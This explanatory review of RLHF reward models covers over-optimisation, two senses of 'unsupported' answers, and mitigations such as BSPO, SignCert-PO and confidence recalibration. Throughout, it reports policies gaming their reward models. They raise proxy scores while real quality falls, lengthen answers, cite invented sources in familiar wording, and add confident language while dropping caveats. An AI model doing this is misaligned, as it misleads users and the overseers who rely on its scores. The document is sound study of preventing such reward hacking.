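# Whether reward models can judge unsupported responses, and how their failures hide over-optimisation

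## Reward models, proxy and gold scores, and two meanings of "unsupported"

A reward model reads a question and an answer and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would favour that answer. Developers use reward models in place of human judges when training the language models behind chatbots, because training requires judgements on far more answers than people could read.

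The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: people judge a sample of answers, developers fit a reward model to those judgements, and developers then train the language model to earn higher scores. The method took its present form in 2017, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes it as the standard approach.

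A reward model's score is an estimate, and it may be less reliable for some answers than for others. This is a particular concern for answers that make claims without evidence and for answers unlike anything in the model's training data. Both kinds are called "unsupported", which can cause confusion.

### Training a reward model from pairs of answers

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers by preference, which produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. In the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked only the best of four answers.

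The reward model begins as a language model. Engineers remove the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, and substitute a layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until its scores fit the human choices as well as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

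$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a labeller picks A. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same thing as log odds, so a difference of 1.5 means odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1. During training, the penalty for each pair (the "loss") is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training lowers A's score relative to B's.

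Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 0.82, because only the difference between them matters. A score therefore has no natural zero, and developers set one by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked on summaries of Reddit posts, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

This arithmetic does not refer to facts or sources. Evidence can affect the score only if it affected the labellers' choices, or if the underlying language model already contains the relevant facts. OpenAI instructed the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT to consider truthfulness, but to prioritise helpfulness during training. It asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

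Labellers also disagree. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy, close to the rate at which labellers agreed. Both figures are for ordinary answers, the kind the labellers had been ranking all along.

The formula rests on assumptions that often fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four:

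- preferences are transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- a single number can capture them;
- only the difference between scores matters; and
- each comparison is independent of the others, with no effect from who made it.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that the formula is unnecessary, since a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. This requirement is weaker but still hard to meet, because the model must correctly rank the answers that optimisation will later produce as well as those that labellers saw.

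### Two ways to optimise the score

The language model that developers train, or from which they draw answers, is the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The loop then repeats many thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

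$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the current policy, π₀ the starting policy, and β the weight of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm in that formula over answers from the current policy. It measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare.

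The penalty limits the effect of a scoring mistake without removing it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution to the penalised problem, in which the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one. If β is 0.5 and the reward model scores one answer a point too high, that answer's probability relative to any correctly scored answer is e², or about 7.4, times what it should be.

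Best-of-n is a simpler method that leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. This selection still changes the distribution over answers, so the new distribution has a KL divergence from the original policy. Beirami and colleagues use the example of a policy with two possible answers, each with a probability of one half. With n = 2, the higher-scoring answer is selected three times in four, and the divergence is 0.13 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, because the selection can at most return the same answer every time.

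Many papers calculate the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 for n = 2 and about 4.5 for n = 256. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which earlier work had assumed was exact, is an upper bound. It is a good approximation when every answer is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one, which is often true of long text.

KL divergence is more useful for tracking one optimisation method than for comparing two. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning increases divergence far more than best-of-n for the same progress. They also point out that a small, targeted change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little divergence.

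### Proxy score and gold score

The proxy score is the score that optimisation pushes up. It usually comes from a reward model, but it may come from a rubric judge (a language model that grades against a written list of criteria) or another automatic checker. The gold score is the score that a given study treats as the truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the learned reward as a surrogate for what people value, and notes that a good fit to the preference data does not determine what happens once a policy is chosen to maximise that reward.

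Over-optimisation is optimisation that continues past the point where the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score typically improves at first, so the early part of a training run can look healthy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this pattern in RLHF, in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, and in selection among finished answers.

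The most obvious way to get a gold score is to ask people. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies to different degrees and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. But each policy needs many new judgements, and the differences between neighbouring policies may be small. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with a model. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They could then optimise a policy against a proxy and measure its gold score at any stage.

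The gold model is normally larger than the proxy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and their largest proxy had 1.3 billion. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because its labels are consistent, while human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

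Later studies have kept this design. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter reward models to get the gold score, and built the proxies on models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They also checked the gold score against two language-model judges from an unrelated family, which agreed with it on 85% and 86% of 444 test pairs.

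A gold model approximates human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, including cases where labellers choose an answer that looks right but isn't. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to people. If the proxy and gold models are both given only the text of an answer, a convincing invented reference could raise both scores for a claim that has no evidence, and the experiment would record no gap between them.

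### Evidence and training data

In the everyday sense, an unsupported claim lacks adequate evidence in the answer, its sources or the world. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines a related property, whether a statement is attributable to identified sources, first for statements that stand on their own and then for those whose meaning depends on context. Wang and colleagues asked language models about roughly 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist. Any specific detail about one of these is clearly unsupported, because there is no evidence for it.

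Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use "unsupported" differently. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Dai and colleagues write β(a|s) for the probability that token a comes next after s in the answers in the reward model's training data, where s is the prompt and the text so far. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight above. A token is supported if β(a|s) is greater than zero, and a response is unsupported if it contains even one unsupported token.

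"Out-of-support" is a clearer name for such a response. A language model that estimates these probabilities gives almost every token some small chance, so in practice the term means a response with steps that were absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. Dai and colleagues found that their proxy agreed with the gold model much less often on these responses.

The two properties depend on different things. If a developer collected new preference pairs and retrained the reward model, some out-of-support responses would no longer be out of support, but the evidence for their claims would not change.

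### Unsupported, unverifiable and false

An unsupported claim may be true, for example when a language model happens to guess a town's population correctly. A claim taken from a respectable reference book has evidence behind it but may still be false because of a misprint.

Whether a claim is verifiable depends on who or what is checking it. A claim is unverifiable if the scorer has no means of checking it, even if good evidence exists. For example, a reward model that sees only the answer cannot verify a quotation from a genuine document in a closed archive, but an archivist with access can do so easily. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with human evaluators, in an experiment where people trained a robotic hand to grasp an object. The evaluators saw flat images and could not tell whether the hand had reached the object or only moved between it and the camera, so they approved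 of both.

Access to the material may not be enough either, because evaluators can fail to check claims that they could have checked. Casper and colleagues cite a study of machine-written summaries in which evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### One question, four answers

Consider the question: "How often do two researchers agree on which of two summaries is better?" Suppose that the reward model's training data consists of answers in ordinary English sentences, with citations to many different authors and surveys. Four possible answers are:

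- Familiar form, real source: "About 73% of the time, according to Stiennon and colleagues (2020)."
- Familiar form, invented source: "About 73% of the time, according to the Harwick Readers' Survey (2017)."
- Unusual form, real source: "73/100 :: pair-agreement :: src = Stiennon and colleagues, 2020"
- Unusual form, invented source: "73/100 :: pair-agreement :: src = Harwick Readers' Survey, 2017"

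The figure is correct in all four, since Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement among researchers, give or take 4 points. The Harwick survey does not exist, so an answer that cites it gives a false source for the figure and no evidence that it is correct.

The plain sentence that cites Harwick is therefore unsupported in the evidence sense, but it is well within the reward model's training data. The coded line that cites Stiennon and colleagues has a sound source, but its string of colons and abbreviations is out-of-support. These two cases show that neither meaning implies the other. An answer can also be unsupported in both senses, like the coded line that cites Harwick, and we could not tell from its score, whether low or high, which fault was responsible.

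A scorer that cannot look anything up may be unable to verify either citation, including the real one. A reward model that gave low scores to every unfamiliar name would penalise real references along with invented ones.

This raises two questions for anyone who trains a policy against such a scorer. Does the scorer fail on these answers, and in particular, does it score them too high? If so, why would developers who watch the score throughout training not notice?

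## Responses unlike the reward model's training data

Extrapolation error is the error a model makes on inputs outside the range of its training data. Reinforcement learning is meant to change how the policy writes, so the reward model eventually has to score kinds of answers that labellers never compared.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early example of this problem in Atari games, where the game's own score measures true performance. The researchers froze their best reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's reward from the model rose, while its actual game score collapsed.

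That result does not show that unfamiliarity was the cause. Testing this requires comparing the reward model's mistakes on familiar and unfamiliar outputs. Dai and colleagues did this for a language model in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Sorting responses by their tokens

The sorting rule counts a response as supported only if every token in it has a probability β(a|s) above zero in the reward model's training data. Dai and colleagues estimate β with the reward model itself. They keep the original layer that predicts the next token, add the usual scoring layer beside it, and train both together with the loss

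$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \beta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\big]$$

where y_w is the preferred answer in a pair and y_l the other one. The first term is the ordinary preference loss. The second trains the model to predict the answers in the data token by token, and its weight α is only 0.01. On held-out pairs, the combined model was about as accurate as a standard reward model.

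In practice, the threshold is 0.0001 instead of zero, which makes the rule a test of the least likely token in a response. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, would pass, even though the whole answer would have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. An ordinary answer could fail because it contains one rare surname, whether or not the person exists.

Dai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the gold model, using 57,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those examples. They optimised the policy, Alpaca-7B, with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and no KL penalty.

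They collected all the responses that the policy produced during training and paired each one with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy was correct if it gave the higher score to the answer that the gold model also scored higher. Guessing would be correct half the time. They ran the experiment three times with different random seeds:

| Run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on out-of-support responses | Difference (points) |
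|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on its test set. The share of unsupported responses grew during training. Dai and colleagues conclude that unsupported tokens are an effective sign that a reward model can no longer judge a response, and that extrapolation error is a primary cause of over-optimisation.

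### What the drop in accuracy means

The table shows that the proxy made more mistakes on out-of-support responses, but not whether it scored the trained policy's answers too high or too low, since either error can make it get a pair wrong.

The choice of pairs causes a further difficulty. Every pair sets an answer from the policy in training against one from the initial model. Training pushes up the proxy score, so after a while the proxy probably gives the trained answer the higher score in nearly every pair. If it did so in every pair, it would be correct exactly when the gold model also favoured the trained answer, and its "accuracy" would simply be the trained policy's win rate under the gold model. More generally, if the proxy favours the initial model's answer in a fraction q of pairs, then

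$$\big|\,\text{accuracy} - \text{gold win rate}\,\big| \le q$$

If the proxy favours the trained answer in 95 of 100 pairs and the gold model favours it in 58, the proxy's accuracy must be between 53% and 63%, however well it tells answers apart.

At the start of training, by contrast, both answers come from nearly the same model, the proxy scores each one higher about half the time, and its accuracy measures how well it ranks them. Out-of-support responses become more common later, so the two columns of the table may partly measure different things. If so, the fall in average accuracy from 74% to 60% would partly be another measure of how far the gold score lags behind the proxy score late in training, which is what extrapolation error is supposed to explain.

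This is an inference from the experiment's design. The paper does not rule it out, because it does not report how often the proxy favoured the trained answer or whether it scored out-of-support responses too high on average.

If the inference is right, we learn less from the experiment about what causes the errors but more about their direction. If the proxy almost always favours the trained answer and the gold model disagrees in about 40% of pairs, the proxy is scoring many trained answers too high relative to the initial ones. If the proxy's choices were more evenly split, the drop in accuracy would be better evidence that unfamiliar answers confuse the proxy, but we would not know whether the proxy scored them too high or too low.

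Length may also explain some of the reward model's failures on unsupported responses, because a longer response has more chances to include an unsupported token. If each token independently had one chance in 1,000 of being unsupported, about 10% of 100-token responses would be unsupported, compared with 33% of 400-token responses. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, the PPO-trained policy's answers grew until they approached the maximum length. Dai and colleagues also cite earlier work that found policies often raise their scores by writing more.

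The stage of training also matters, because a policy that has been optimised more against the proxy will have found more of the proxy's mistakes, including mistakes on familiar wording. Comparing supported and out-of-support responses of equal length from the same point in training would help to separate these explanations. The reported accuracies do not come from such a comparison.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with win rates by comparing proxy and gold models on pairs in which both answers came from the current policy. The proxy therefore could not do well or badly simply by favouring the trained side. The proxy's accuracy still fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. In the standard runs on summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia proxy averaged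 52.9% over training, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 proxy averaged 65.8%. A larger Pythia proxy lost accuracy more slowly than the smaller one.

This is better evidence that reward models lose their ability to rank answers as the policy changes. But the answers' difference from the training data may not explain all of the loss, because optimisation can also make a policy's answers more alike, and two similar answers are harder to rank even when both resemble the training data.

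A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of other models' answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the policy's own answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. In reward hacking, the policy's score from the reward model rises without a matching improvement in quality.

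### From unreliable scores to scores that are too high

Even a reward model whose errors average zero will tend to over-score the answers that optimisation selects. Suppose ten answers to a prompt are equally good. Five resemble the reward model's training data, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The other five are unlike that data, and the standard deviation is 1 point. All the errors are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, so the model has no bias for or against either group.

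Best-of-10 will still choose an unfamiliar answer about 92% of the time, and that answer's score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, occurs because the scores of unfamiliar answers include the largest errors in both directions, and best-of-10 keeps only the answer with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does the same thing more gradually. Answers that the reward model scores too high become more common in the policy's output, and good answers that it scores too low become rare. An error that hardly mattered when developers fitted the reward model can therefore determine what the policy learns.

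Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a policy chooses among eight actions. They designed the proxy to score two actions highest even though their true value is below average. Standard training converged on those two, and the true reward collapsed. Because the researchers built this error into the proxy, the example shows how optimisation treats an over-scored action, but not how often real reward models over-score one.

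Reward models do not always over-score unfamiliar responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures the direction of error on a policy's own answers, which pairwise accuracy cannot do. Its reward is a probability that an answer is correct, and the questions had an answer key, so the researchers could subtract the true accuracy from the average reward. (This subtraction is meaningless for an ordinary reward model because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero.) The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 answers in each run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. A second type of judge, used for comparison, undervalued correct answers about twice as much.

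So a scorer can remain slightly too cautious while the policy changes. But 100 steps is a short run, and Ono and colleagues trained their Pythia policies for 2,000. Selection was also limited in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, because the policy learned from groups of eight answers, and in 57% of those groups the answers were all right or all wrong. Questions with an answer key are an easier case than open-ended requests, where nobody can say exactly what the score should have been.

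### A penalty for unsupported tokens

If unfamiliar tokens lead to inflated scores, a policy that avoids them should over-optimise less. Dai and colleagues based their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), on this idea.

The method changes how training assigns value to individual tokens. A reward model normally scores only the finished answer, so the algorithm needs some way to credit the tokens that led to it. It does this with a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward to expect if the policy writes token a after text s and then continues as usual. The standard rule for updating this estimate is the Bellman operator:

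$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here s′ is the text after adding token a, and γ is a discount factor below 1. In words, the value of a token is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy is likely to write next. BSPO uses this rule only for supported tokens:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{\beta} Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{T}^{\pi} Q(s,a) & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > 0 \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

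Q_min is r_min/(1 − γ), the total from receiving the lowest possible reward at every step. An unsupported token gets this value even if the reward model would have scored the finished answer highly, so the policy learns to avoid the token. A supported token keeps its ordinary value once the policy stops following it with unsupported ones. A KL penalty, by contrast, discourages moving away from the starting policy even where the reward model has plenty of data.

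Dai and colleagues prove that applying the operator repeatedly converges to a single set of values. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy improves at every step until it has the best proxy score of any policy that uses only supported tokens. A policy that repeats a false claim can still satisfy this theorem if the claim is in familiar wording and the reward model over-scores it. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer.

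In the experiments with a gold model, BSPO raised both the proxy and gold scores with all three sizes of proxy, while most of the alternatives over-optimised. Over-optimisation under the traditional methods coincided with a sharp rise in the number of unsupported tokens per response, which stayed low under BSPO. The pattern was similar when the researchers added 15% label noise, and on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm. BSPO worked well with a threshold between 0.0001 and 0.000001, but improved more slowly at 0.001 and 0.0000001.

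One of the alternatives, constrained PPO, is designed to hold the proxy score near the level at which earlier runs began to over-optimise. It did so, but the gold score continued to change. Dai and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO beat standard PPO in 62% of comparisons but beat BSPO in only 26%.

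These results are stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the accuracy test, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the outcome changed too. But standard PPO also drove answers towards the maximum length and BSPO did not, so part of the benefit may have come from shorter answers.

### GPT-4o as the judge

Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison without a gold reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on the UltraFeedback preferences, and it reached 82.9% accuracy on test pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used in place of human evaluators, compared answers from the initial model and from two checkpoints of each method. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a higher number means a stronger player.

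| Method | Elo at step 79 | Elo at step 158 | Win rate against initial model at step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model (no training) | 1178 | 1178 | n/a |
| Standard PPO | 1182 | 1164 | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 1202 | 1195 | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 | 61.5% |

The proxy score rose under all three methods, so standard PPO shows the expected pattern of a rising proxy score and a falling rating. Dai and colleagues call the fall in rating severe, but the win rate against the initial model fell from 50.8% to 46.8%, and they give no error bars. If the test had used 250 prompts, for example, the standard error of each win rate would be about 3 percentage points, and neither PPO figure would differ clearly from 50%, although BSPO's 61.5% would. The test is therefore better evidence that BSPO helps than that standard PPO did harm, though its judge was still a language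 model.

### Replication and newer detectors

Ono and colleagues tested BSPO independently. They found no public code, so they wrote their own version from the paper and tuned its threshold for each dataset. The table shows how often a gold model rated each policy's answers above reference answers, on the Reddit summaries and the AlpacaFarm instructions. SignCert-PO is their own method, and "standard" is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm with no special protection against over-optimisation.

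| Task and policy | Before training | Standard | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% (one run) | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 63.1% (one run) | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 31.3% (one run) | 48.6% |
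| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.8% (one run) | 50.8% |

BSPO clearly improved on standard training for the two smaller summarisation policies, and with Qwen2.5 1.5B it did best of any method. With the two larger summarisation policies, it did much worse than standard training. On AlpacaFarm, it did slightly better than standard training but worse than no training.

Four of the six BSPO figures come from a single run, and researchers who are proposing a rival method have less reason to perfect someone else's. The mixed results still weaken the case that BSPO is a general solution. In the first row, moreover, standard training had reached 55.8% at its best point before it fell to 21.0%, so stopping at the right moment would have beaten BSPO. (A developer without a gold score would not know when that moment was.)

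SignCert-PO looks for unreliable scores in a different way. The standard algorithm compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, and makes the answer more likely if it is above average. SignCert-PO calculates how small a change to the reward model's final layer would move an answer to the other side of the average:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

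A_j is the gap between answer j's score and the group's average score, h_j is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and h̄ is the group's average representation. Δ is small when the answer's score is close to average or the answer is unlike the rest of its group. Training gives answers with a small Δ less weight or reverses their updates.

In practice, Ono and colleagues found that the lowest weights went mainly to answers with scores close to the average, and that unusual representations mattered much less. A version that ignored the representations still reached 54.3% in the first setting, against 40.4% for BSPO. Much of the avoidable damage in that setting seems to have come from scores close to the average, which familiar answers can also receive.

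Another approach is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats over-optimisation as a mismatch between the answers in the preference data, which came from the starting policy, and the answers that the current policy writes. Its method retrains the reward model on the same preferences but gives more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce, which requires knowing how probable each answer was under the starting policy. When Ono and colleagues added the method to standard training in the first setting, the win rate rose from 21.0% to 57.6% in a single run. Reweighting cannot supply comparisons missing from the data, so it should help most when the policy's new answers are rare in the data but not absent.

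For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a detector that needs prompts but no preference labels. A predictor network learns to reproduce another network's output on the policy's typical answers. Its error is larger on unusual answers, so the method lowers an answer's score as the error grows. Reinforcement learning researchers first used this error as a bonus to encourage agents to explore. The method depends on the reward model being reliable on the policy's typical answers, which it may not be if the preference data came from a different model.

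A reward model may score a response unreliably even when the response resembles its training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines policies trained with DPO at several levels of β, the setting that controls how closely a policy stays to its starting point. The researchers measured how far each policy's answers lay from the centre of the reward model's training data, using the model's internal representations. Policies that stayed closer to their starting point wrote answers closer to the centre, but several reward models disagreed more about how to score them. Both trends held across every level tested. The researchers suggest that the low diversity of the answers contributed to the disagreement. Their measure is limited because it compares each answer with the average of the training data, and an answer can be close to that average without resembling any particular answer in the data.

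## Responses whose claims lack evidence

The plain sentence citing the invented Harwick survey used familiar wording, but its claim was unsupported. A reward model that cannot check such a claim may score the answer on superficial features: how certain it sounds, how specific it is, what reasons it gives and whether it cites sources.

Confident wording is some evidence that an answer is correct. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine language models, using 49 different prompts. Answers that expressed certainty, such as "I'm confident", were correct 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt and 25% for guessing. A reward model that gave confident answers a modest bonus would therefore favour correct answers on average. But nearly half of the confident answers were wrong, and a policy can learn to write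 "I'm confident" without learning any new facts.

If a reward model generally scores confident or well-referenced answers highly, that does not prove it is faulty. A better test is to change how confident or well-referenced an answer looks while keeping its claim and evidence the same. If the score rises, the increase can only come from the change in appearance.

### Certainty

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a test of this kind. They used RewardBench, a public collection of prompts that each come with a better answer (the "chosen" one) and a worse answer (the "rejected" one). They added an instruction to state confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, then made two copies of each answer. One copy ended with a random high score, from 7 to 10, and the other with a random low score, from 0 to 3. The scorers were ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B,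 a policy trained with DPO. (The probabilities that a DPO policy gives to answers imply a score for each one, so it can stand in for a reward model.)

Both scorers consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, for rejected answers as well as chosen ones. When Leng and colleagues put high numbers on the rejected answers and low numbers on the chosen ones, the scorers picked the rejected answer far more often than when neither answer had a number.

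The two copies of an answer were identical apart from the number, so length, tone and correctness cannot explain the preference. However, the test records which copy wins but not by how much. It always compares a high number with a low one, so it also cannot show whether the high number raises the score or the low number lowers it.

In training, a bonus for emphasis would teach a policy to add words like "definitely", and a penalty for expressing doubt would teach it to remove caveats, including those that warn readers that a claim lacks evidence.

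People seem to penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to trivia questions, without the answers, and asked whether they would rely on each reply or look the answer up later. People relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones such as "The answer is" about as often. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also found that annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty in the preference datasets that developers use in training. A reward model fitted to those annotators' choices would tend to mark down even justified caveats.

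The test by Leng and colleagues also involves both meanings of "unsupported". They point out that preference datasets rarely include stated confidence scores, so an answer that ends with one is probably out-of-support for the reward model. But unfamiliarity alone gives no reason to expect errors that consistently favour the higher number. More likely, the reward models had learned to favour confident-sounding language from ordinary answers and applied the same preference to the numbers.

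To see whether the bias reaches the policy, Leng and colleagues compared two public models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, on common-sense questions. The models' stated confidence was spread across the scale before training and concentrated near the top afterwards. This comparison does not isolate the reward model's effect, because preference training changes many things at once.

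A second experiment comes closer, because it changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues retrained an existing reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(y_c, h) - r(y_c, l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(r(y_r, l) - r(y_r, h)\big)\Big]$$

where y_c is the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and h and l are high and low confidence scores. The first term teaches the model to score a chosen answer higher when it states high confidence. The second teaches it to score a rejected answer higher when it states low confidence.

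They then trained policies with the original and retrained reward models on the same prompts. With the retrained model, the policy's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. For Llama3-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller than with standard PPO, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. This is good evidence that how a reward model scores confidence affects how confident the policy sounds.

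The loss does not refer to evidence, though. It treats every chosen answer as one that deserves confidence, and labellers may have chosen an answer whose claims are unsupported. A second method from the same paper has a similar limitation. It leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score during training:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1 and an answer scores 2. Its final score is 3 with full stated confidence and 1 with none. An invented answer that the reward model scores above average would therefore still get a higher final score by stating more confidence.

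More recent evidence comes from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*. They examined five public reward models, four of them from papers published in 2024, for sensitivity to seven features of style, including confidence and hedging. Each of these reward models calculates its score in the final layer as w·h + b, where h is the model's internal representation of the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Liu and colleagues found a direction C in the representation that varies with a given feature, and subtracted some of that direction from the weights:

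$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

When λ is 1, the edited score is no longer linearly correlated with the detected feature. For each feature, Liu and colleagues chose the λ that changed scores the most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. Their method then selects up to four features to correct for each new dataset, without using the preference labels.

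In test pairs where the better answer had the plainer style, the unedited reward models picked it 52.5% of the time on average, little better than chance. They usually favoured the more polished but worse answer on chat questions, where their accuracy was only 26%, but they were right on 85% of safety questions. After the edits, overall accuracy rose to 60.8% and accuracy on chat questions to 44.8%.

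It is unclear how much of this was due to confidence. In Liu and colleagues' examples for one reward model, the method corrected for confidence on two of three datasets, with a λ of only 0.25 each time, compared with 0.5 and 1.5 for length. A small λ is only weak evidence that confidence mattered less, because λ also depends on how much an edit reduces accuracy. Another of their benchmarks tests assertive wording, appeals to authority and concreteness separately, but the paper combines these with four other tests into a single accuracy, which rose from 67.0% to 73.9%.

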